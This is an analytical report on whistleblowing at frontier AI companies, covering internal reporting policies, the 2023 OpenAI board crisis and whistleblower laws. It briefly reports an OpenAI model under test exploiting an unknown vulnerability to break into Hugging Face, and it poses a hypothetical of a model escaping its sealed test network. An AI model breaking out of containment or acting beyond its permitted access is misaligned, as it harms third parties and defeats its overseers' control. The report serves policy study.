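Companies have only partly met the second principle. All the main American companies say they accept anonymous reports, but the letter asked for anonymity that staff could verify and for a process that reached the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, which may well be true, but employees cannot check it. A reporter is also easier to identify when only three people ran the test. Companies protect reports to regulators, but none has published an anonymous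 process that delivers concerns to an independent expert organisation.

The nearest thing to that organisation is Third Opinion, a service AIWI runs from outside the companies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes how insiders can use it to put questions to independent experts anonymously. They must not reveal confidential information, so the tester could ask what sort of success rate should cause alarm but could not show anybody the results.

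The third principle is harder to judge from documents, because a culture of open criticism depends on how colleagues and managers behave. OpenAI says it values internal disagreement and debate. It also lists as misconduct the "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", without an exception there for safety. It protects reports to government agencies and Congress, and it does not require employees to notify the company first. Going to a regulator or legislator is therefore much safer under OpenAI's rules than speaking to a newspaper.

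Companies have met the fourth principle least. One item in the index covers protection for responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 0 on it, OpenAI 5 and Google DeepMind 10, though Google DeepMind's score is based on the company's description of its private rules. Among the published policies, OpenAI's European appendix comes closest. It notes that the law may protect someone who goes public after an internal or official report brought no timely action, or who reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation.

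An OpenAI employee in Dublin may therefore have something close to the fourth principle, while a colleague in San Francisco gets nothing like it from the same document. The difference comes from European whistleblower law, which OpenAI has to follow in Ireland. That law also partly answers the question the letter left open, because a missed legal deadline is easier to prove than an "inadequate" process.

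By the signatories' own reasoning, the failure on the second principle matters more, because they were willing to give up immediate public disclosure in exchange for a trustworthy way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. No company has published a process that meets all of those conditions, so under the letter's terms, which the companies have never agreed to, employees would still be free to go to the public first.

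### Practice behind the policy

A published policy lets employees and outsiders see who handles a report and what the company has promised, but it is much weaker evidence that the company will keep its promise. Transformer pointed out that most OpenAI staff are employed at will, which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warned that a policy does not usually create rights that an employee can enforce in court, and it advised insiders with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before using their company's channel.

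AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and given the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy, and the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company, but found that it gives reporters no way to appeal an outcome and doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from executives. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so its praise probably deserves more weight than its criticism, though anyone can read the policy and confirm that it has no appeal process.

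Experience in finance suggests that reporting internally can be risky. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the whistleblowers in 95% of documented retaliation cases. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, those who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3). The true ratio could be quite different, because successful cases are not typical. Part of the explanation is that a company cannot punish a person it doesn't know about, which is a good argument for the verifiable anonymity the letter insists on.

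A written ban on retaliation does little to settle disputes over why an employee was dismissed. In January 2026, the month of its new policy, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and colleagues deciding whether to report a concern may have no better information.

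Published figures on how companies handle reports would help more than longer policies. The index includes a point for measuring how a reporting system performs, including what became of reports, how many were anonymous and how often reporters suffered retaliation, but all nine companies scored zero on it. Anthropic has come closest by promising to monitor and review its system. It has also informally shared some information about the system's use with METR, and AIWI has urged it to publish such information regularly.

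Even good statistics would be hard to interpret, because a company with three reports a year may be very safe, or its staff may be too frightened to use the system. If one reporter in twenty suffers retaliation, a company that receives 20 reports a year still has a 36% chance of a year without a single case, so one such year would prove little. Several years of figures, combined with an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would feel safe reporting a concern, would be much more informative. The index recommends such a survey and suggests that at least 70% of staff should say they would.

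In September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways the company did not intend, along with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company was also rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI could publish a similar series on employees' concerns, with names and secrets removed, to show how many reached the board committee and how many changed a decision.

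## Warnings taken to the board

The board of directors is the highest authority an employee can warn without going outside the company. A director can question the executives, ask for documents or press for an outside review, and a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, after the company's chief scientist and its chief technology officer had privately complained about him to directors. Altman was reinstated five days later, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

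Outsiders can follow those days closely because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, and the jury saw depositions, text messages and internal documents. Many of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and Musk runs a rival AI company, so their evidence may be biased.

### What the directors did not know

A board oversees a company without running it. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofit governance, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a board's most important duties, according to Piedmont Exedra. To do that well, directors need information about the chief executive from other people.

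OpenAI's board had six members that autumn. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met.

The outside directors missed several important events. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists some of them, and Keach Hagey described in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 how directors found out about them.

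| Event | What Altman told the board | How directors found out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review of three contested additions to GPT-4 | A joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved all three | Toner asked for proof and learned that it had approved one |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval | Nothing | An employee stopped a director in a corridor |
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Nothing | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter |
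| Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Not that he owned it | A director overheard a conversation at a dinner party |

The first came to light because a director checked something Altman had said. The directors learned of the others more or less by accident and could not know how much else they had missed. Toner testified that she had grown used to the board being uninformed. She concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

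OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, so Altman may not have thought the launch worth mentioning to the board. The GPT-4 approvals are harder to explain innocently, because the board received false information about them. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

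### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, first complained to Altman. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she objected to "constant panic" over projects and people, and asked him to raise his doubts about her work with her instead of with others. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* quotes the document at length. Murati later shared her concerns with directors and passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever.

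Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said in a deposition that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this happened only after several directors had left. The wait delayed his warning by about a year, before any manager had a chance to soften it. An employee who thinks the directors are loyal to the chief executive has little reason to approach them.

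When Sutskever approached the outside directors, they asked him for evidence. He compiled a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

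One part of the memo bears directly on safety. In testimony Peters covers in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department thought a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Asked whether this was true, she said no. The rest of the case against Altman was mostly about how he managed people, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". The memo is therefore only partly a bypass warning in the sense used here, though it is also a safety problem if a chief executive misstates what a safety review requires.

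Sutskever had checked very little of what Murati told him. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, and he later realised that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. His claim that Altman had lost an earlier job over similar behaviour came from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. The memo named other people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors ever spoke to them. A warning that bypasses the reporting line can evidently still lose accuracy, because the people who carry it are repeating what somebody else saw.

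A second complaint adds evidence only if it is independent of the first. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that the chief executive is misleading the board, and that a senior colleague is four times as likely to complain if it is true as if it is false. One complaint raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. If the second person is only repeating the first, it stays at 50%. OpenAI's directors had other evidence, since Sutskever also described conflicting things that Altman had told him personally, and Toner had found out about the GPT-4 approvals herself. But a 52-page memo built largely from one colleague's screenshots probably looked like stronger corroboration than it was.

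### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The announcement the next day said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples.

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He called the directors' handling of it "amateur city" and offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow. McCauley testified that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt.

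More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Murati, the first to sign, and Sutskever, who also signed, had together given the directors dozens of pages of written evidence.

Murati's stated reasons were that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he did not want the company destroyed and had not expected staff to feel strongly about Altman's removal either way. But the directors had explained their case to Murati, who texted Altman in the early hours of Monday 20 November that they had "walked me through all the reasons". In testimony that Field reports, Toner said Murati wanted to know how the wind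 was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to justify the decision and did not see that her own support would have done much to justify it.

Altman returned that week. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Nadella acknowledged that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and that the Microsoft group had vetoed at least two, though he described this as offering suggestions.

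### Secrecy and proof

The directors could have answered the staff letter by publishing the memo, but according to Hagey, they felt they could not reveal that Murati had provided some of their most detailed evidence. They had also counted on her to calm the staff. Removing her name would have done little to hide her role, since many of the screenshots came from her own exchanges with Altman.

A private report can persuade a board without giving it anything it can use to persuade others. This is manageable if the directors only mean to ask questions, because they don't need to convince anyone outside the boardroom. But if they dismiss someone, they have to convince employees who can resign and investors who can withdraw support. In Leveson's terms, OpenAI's board had feedback and, on paper, the means to act on it, but its control failed because the people below it could refuse to accept the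 dismissal.

Before the vote, the directors might have avoided this by asking Murati and Sutskever whether each would defend the decision in public. If either refused, the directors would have had reason to treat the material as a lead and look for evidence they could show. They could also have hired an outside firm to interview a larger group of staff, so that no finding rested on one recognisable source. Sutskever criticised his fellow directors for rushing the process, and said in his deposition that second-hand knowledge ought to be "an invitation for further investigation".

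An investigation carries its own danger, however, because interviewing twenty people about the chief executive would almost certainly alert him. Sutskever had kept his memo secret for fear of that. The directors also had to worry about losing their majority, since they had four votes against two and could not afford to lose two directors. Toner had recently published a paper that praised Anthropic and implicitly criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever had at one point supported removing her from the board. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner out. Acting quickly was a reasonable response to the risk of losing their majority, but it meant the directors had to make their case to the staff without having prepared one.

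### The law firm's review

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to examine the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors were entitled to dismiss him, although his conduct did not require it, and that they acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

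This mostly matches what the directors said under oath. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", with no single cause. Nobody has testified that the directors thought a particular model was about to hurt people.

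But the finding does not rule out safety as part of the directors' concerns. Two of their examples, the GPT-4 approvals and the India test, were about safety reviews, and GPT-4 Turbo is a third if Murati's account is right. The examples were evidence of dishonesty rather than of a dangerous product, so a summary that sorted the directors' concerns by subject could truthfully leave safety out. Schizer argued that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model later proved safe. He was answering a hypothetical question from the side that had hired him, but his point holds regardless. Directors who cannot trust what they hear about safety reviews cannot judge whether the products are safe, and McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

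OpenAI released only its own summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed these incidents. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the failure to tell the public what had happened worried her most about the affair. The trial did not settle the question either. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The current board still has confidence in Altman, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright".

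### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner was much more junior than Murati and Sutskever, who were among the most senior people at OpenAI, and his warning was more clearly about safety. He was a researcher on the team that Sutskever led with Jan Leike. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets, including its trained models. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information.

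That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shown the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors, and the board pressed management about security. Management was unhappy, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, it told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said that a company lawyer had asked him about his loyalty and what he had done during the November crisis.

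OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI has published documents that would settle the dispute. Aschenbrenner admits sharing an internal paper with outsiders, which is a normal reason for discipline. But he also gives a specific account of being warned for writing to directors, and OpenAI's brief denial addressed why he was dismissed, not the warning. If a company punishes a leak more severely because the employee had earlier gone to the board, the punishment is partly retaliation, and colleagues who learn of it have good reason to avoid the board.

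By his own account, the memo got the directors' attention. It seems to have lost him management's goodwill because the directors then asked the executives about it. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so directors have no standard safety test they can order themselves. They have to ask the company's own experts, who work for the executives. If the tester in the earlier example told a director about the 4 successful attacks in 20, the director's first question to management would probably reveal that somebody on a team of three had talked.

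### Who receives a warning now

In May 2024, OpenAI created a board committee responsible for safety, the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Its members included D'Angelo, the only director who received Sutskever's memo and kept his seat. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee became part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

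This body is better placed to receive warnings than the board of 2023 was. Its chair can understand a test report, and it can hold back a release. Delaying a release is much easier to defend to staff and investors than dismissing a popular chief executive, and it does less damage if the warning is wrong. But the body still depends on management for most of what it hears, and OpenAI's published rules give staff no address for contacting it directly. Former employees can still argue their case in public. Three whom OpenAI had dismissed did so in a letter published in October 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

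The Safety Advisory Group is a worse place to take a warning for employees who distrust management, because its members are company leaders. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness team, testified that she had worried about the loss of safety experience on the board after November 2023. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, and she left. Dissolving a team like hers can leave a committee in place but remove the people most likely to send it warnings.

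At Anthropic, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is a director, so these reports technically reach the board. But she is also a senior executive and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, which makes her awkward to approach about his decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust looks more promising because its members own no shares in the company and help choose its directors, but Anthropic has not published a way for staff to contact them.

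Either company could open a direct route cheaply. It would be harder to let directors follow up on a warning without exposing its source, but routine checks would help. If a committee asks to see raw test results only after a tip, executives can infer from every request that somebody has talked. If it also requests the results of 12 randomly chosen tests a year, and makes one further request after a tip, the chance that any given request came from an informant is 1 in 13, or about 8%. The random requests would also be useful in themselves, since Toner discovered the truth about the GPT-4 approvals by asking for proof.

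Toner and McCauley ended up with less faith in boards. In a 2024 Economist article, reported by Fortune (2024), they argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

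## Warnings taken to regulators and lawmakers, and the law that protects them

An employee who takes a warning to the government needs an official who can make the company act and a law that bars the company from retaliating. As the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argues, American law mostly protects private-sector employees who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worry AI staff do not involve breaking the law.

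Congress has dealt with this gap one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces the pattern back to a 1978 law for nuclear workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* includes a provision for staff whose employers received money from the 2009 economic stimulus. AI staff therefore depend on one of these laws happening to cover their case. At publicly traded companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect them if the warning also exposes securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

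Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code forbids federal contractors to punish an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to a member of Congress, an inspector general or the official overseeing the contract, among others. Several frontier AI companies sell to the government, so some of their staff may have more protection than they realise. But a company would probably argue that the danger has to relate to the contract.

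### Two warnings sent to Washington

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures from innocent requests. In December 2023 he reported a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. He deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He later told CNBC that the product team received more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day and had time only for the worst problems.

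On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and he complained that the Android app was rated suitable for all ages. The rating was the most useful part of the complaint for the FTC, because the agency enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, sue, and negotiate settlements that bind a company for years, but it has no general power to order a company to make its model safer.

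The FTC confirmed it had received the letter, but no public action against Copilot Designer followed. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts Jones had described, so the press coverage probably achieved more than the letter. Jones also took a legal risk by writing to the FTC. The FTC Act does not forbid retaliation against people who send the agency tips, and Sarbanes-Oxley would have helped him only if Microsoft had misled its shareholders.

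William Saunders, who had signed the right to warn letter after leaving OpenAI, testified on 17 September 2024 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified at the same hearing. Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models. He doubted that the company would be ready for AGI, which he thought could arrive in as little as three years.

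The senators could question witnesses in public, seek subpoenas and write new laws, but they could not fine OpenAI or order it to fix its security. Eight months after the hearing, a group of senators that included Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican at the hearing, introduced a bill to protect people who report lapses that could let somebody steal an advanced AI system. The bill covers almost exactly what Saunders had described, though the hearing may not have caused it.

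Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, after the company disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of those incidents. He also asked whether OpenAI had limited what outside investigators could see, and when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. He set a deadline of 24 September, but a letter from a single senator has no legal force.

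### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and they may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

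A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester from the earlier example would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the servers or a researcher on another team who happens to find an alarming result probably would not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The statute sets no minimum probability, so a small chance of a thousand deaths might qualify. Harm to 40 people would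 not, even if it were nearly certain.

Employees qualify for protection more easily by reporting a violation. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, now breaks the law if it violates its own safety framework. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older statute, protects employees in general who report legal violations, and SB 53 preserves that right for staff who are not covered employees. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters mainly for reports of dangers that involve no violation of the law or the framework.

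Covered employees can take a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or state legislators. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, but must first consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. The Act's fines do not apply to retaliation.

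Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must update the person who made the report every month, and at least once a quarter they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. This gives covered staff regular updates and a route to the board, neither of which OpenAI's published policy promises for safety concerns. But a report filed just after a quarterly update could take three months to reach the directors, and the company might have released the model in question by then.

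From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed. It will probably contain the first public figures on safety warnings from AI staff.

### New York and Europe

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law applies to all industries and does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths before it protects people who warn about it. Since 2022, it has covered employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, the state legislature, a regulator or the police. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, but not if, for example, the danger is serious and imminent or they expect the employer to destroy evidence. A court can order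 reinstatement, back pay and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, with punitive damages for wilful retaliation.

The phrase "public health or safety" could exclude some AI dangers. New York courts interpreting an older version of the law refused to treat purely financial wrongdoing as a danger to the public. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital would surely count, but one that only cost a company money might not.

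Like most American law, European Union law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, but the EU regulates much more of what AI companies do. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions that a breach is very likely to happen. Staff may report to the company or go straight to the authorities. If the employer then harms them, it has to prove that it acted for other reasons. An employer cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee who had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary.

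The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials. Until August 2026, the tool's users could not count on the EU whistleblower directive to protect them for reports about the AI Act. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This makes the AI Office a more powerful recipient of warnings than the FTC or California's attorney general.

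Some national laws go further. In Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, the law protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one is breaking a rule. British law has a similar protection, which could cover Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees of private companies across the United States who report certain dangers from AI. In a statement explaining the bill, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and one of its sponsors, said he was concerned that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

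Chuck Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect them for reporting a security lapse that might let somebody steal a state-of-the-art AI system, without having to show any further danger. In each case, they would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the protection of warnings about dangers that break no law the bill's most important feature.

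Under the bill, a protected report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or somebody else "working for the employer" who could investigate. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security, which he sent to directors before the company dismissed him, would test that last category. The memo's subject falls well within the bill's scope, but a company could argue that outside directors don't work for it.

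An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so it might have helped the people OpenAI threatened with the loss of their vested equity, but only if the company made the threat because of a report.

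No federal proposal had become law by early December 2026. Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action since. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House and Senate were already reconciling their versions of that bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the Senate text was still the version its armed services committee had approved. The amendment therefore still needed a floor vote or a place in the final compromise. Lawmakers still disagreed about other parts of the bill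 on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

The Great American AI Act is a much broader draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It includes whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues praise more cautiously than Grassley's. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if the override extended to its employment rules, AI staff in California would have to rely on whatever protection the federal Act contained.

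In July, lawmakers introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and transparency reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### One foreseen escape under each law

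Suppose an engineer maintains the sealed network where a company tests its new model's hacking skills. Only one piece of software separates the model from the internet, and the model is good at finding flaws in that kind of software. The engineer fears the model could get out and break into another company, and guesses the damage would be about $20 million. The manager says testing starts on Monday.

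In 2026, an OpenAI model under test exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. The company would not have intended a break-in, so the employee might have had no violation to report.

In California, $20 million is far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage. The engineer could argue that an escaped model might exceed it, but would probably not be a covered employee anyway. The best option would be to check whether the company's safety framework promises to isolate models during dangerous tests. If it does, the engineer can report a violation under the older Labor Code section. If it says only that the company "may consider" isolation, there is probably nothing to report.

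An engineer in New York would have to explain how a break-in at another company endangers public safety, but would not need to show that their employer had broken a promise. An engineer in the European Union could tell the AI Office that their employer was failing in its duty to reduce serious risks from its most capable models. The employer might reply that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. The engineer could answer that the duty explicitly includes risks from development.

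Under Grassley's bill, the main question would be whether the danger was "substantial and specific". In cases about federal employees, where the phrase is well established, judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how bad it would be. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. A federal appeals court sided with her in 2010, and she got her job back the next year. By those criteria, the engineer has a good case because the warning names a flaw and the test is on Monday. A researcher who fears that models will escape human control within five years has a much weaker case, although the harm could be far worse.

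The answer also depends on the person's job. The table compares the engineer with a safety tester and a contractor who make the same report to the government.

| Law | Safety tester | Network engineer | Contractor | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal law | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether the danger involves lawbreaking or a federal contract |
| SB 53, danger of $20 million | No | No | No | None, because the damage is too small |
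| SB 53, danger above $1 billion | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Who counts as a covered employee |
| California, broken safety framework | Yes | Yes | Probably not | How firmly the company worded its framework |
| New York | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Whether the break-in endangers public safety |
| EU directive and AI Act | Probably | Probably | Probably | Whether the Act covers an unreleased model |
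| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Whether the company failed to respond |

### Closing the gaps, and what it would cost

Critics of SB 53 focus on the people it leaves out. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) does welcome the secure internal channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards. The changes may have been needed to pass the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly listed two technology industry groups as opponents, and three business groups that would oppose it unless it was amended. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding AI safety bill a year earlier.

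Narrow coverage can lose many warnings. Suppose ten people can see a danger and two are covered employees. If each protected person has a 20% chance of reporting it and each unprotected person a 5% chance, the government hears from at least one of them about 58% of the time. Protecting all ten raises this to 89%. The percentages are invented, and colleagues influence one another more than the calculation assumes. Wider coverage would also bring in more unfounded reports, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no extra staff to sort them. But California's restriction filters reports poorly because it selects them by job title, and the person who spots a flaw in the network may not work on safety.

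Another weakness of Grassley's bill is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, which both support the bill, recommends deleting the phrase because the bill does not define it. An engineer may see a danger without knowing what the executives have done about it, and an employee who went straight to Congress would find it harder to show that the company had failed to respond. Without the phrase, the bill would also protect reports of dangers that the company was already handling well, but that seems less harmful than deterring people who can't see what management is doing, especially as the bill already requires a reasonable belief.

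Third-party evaluators fall into another gap. AIWI notes that the bill's coverage extends no further than former employees and independent contractors. Under the bill, an employer is someone who pays the person concerned, so a tester at METR would be protected against METR but probably not against a company that METR tests. That company could respond to an unwelcome report by refusing further access, and evaluators depend on its cooperation to do their work.

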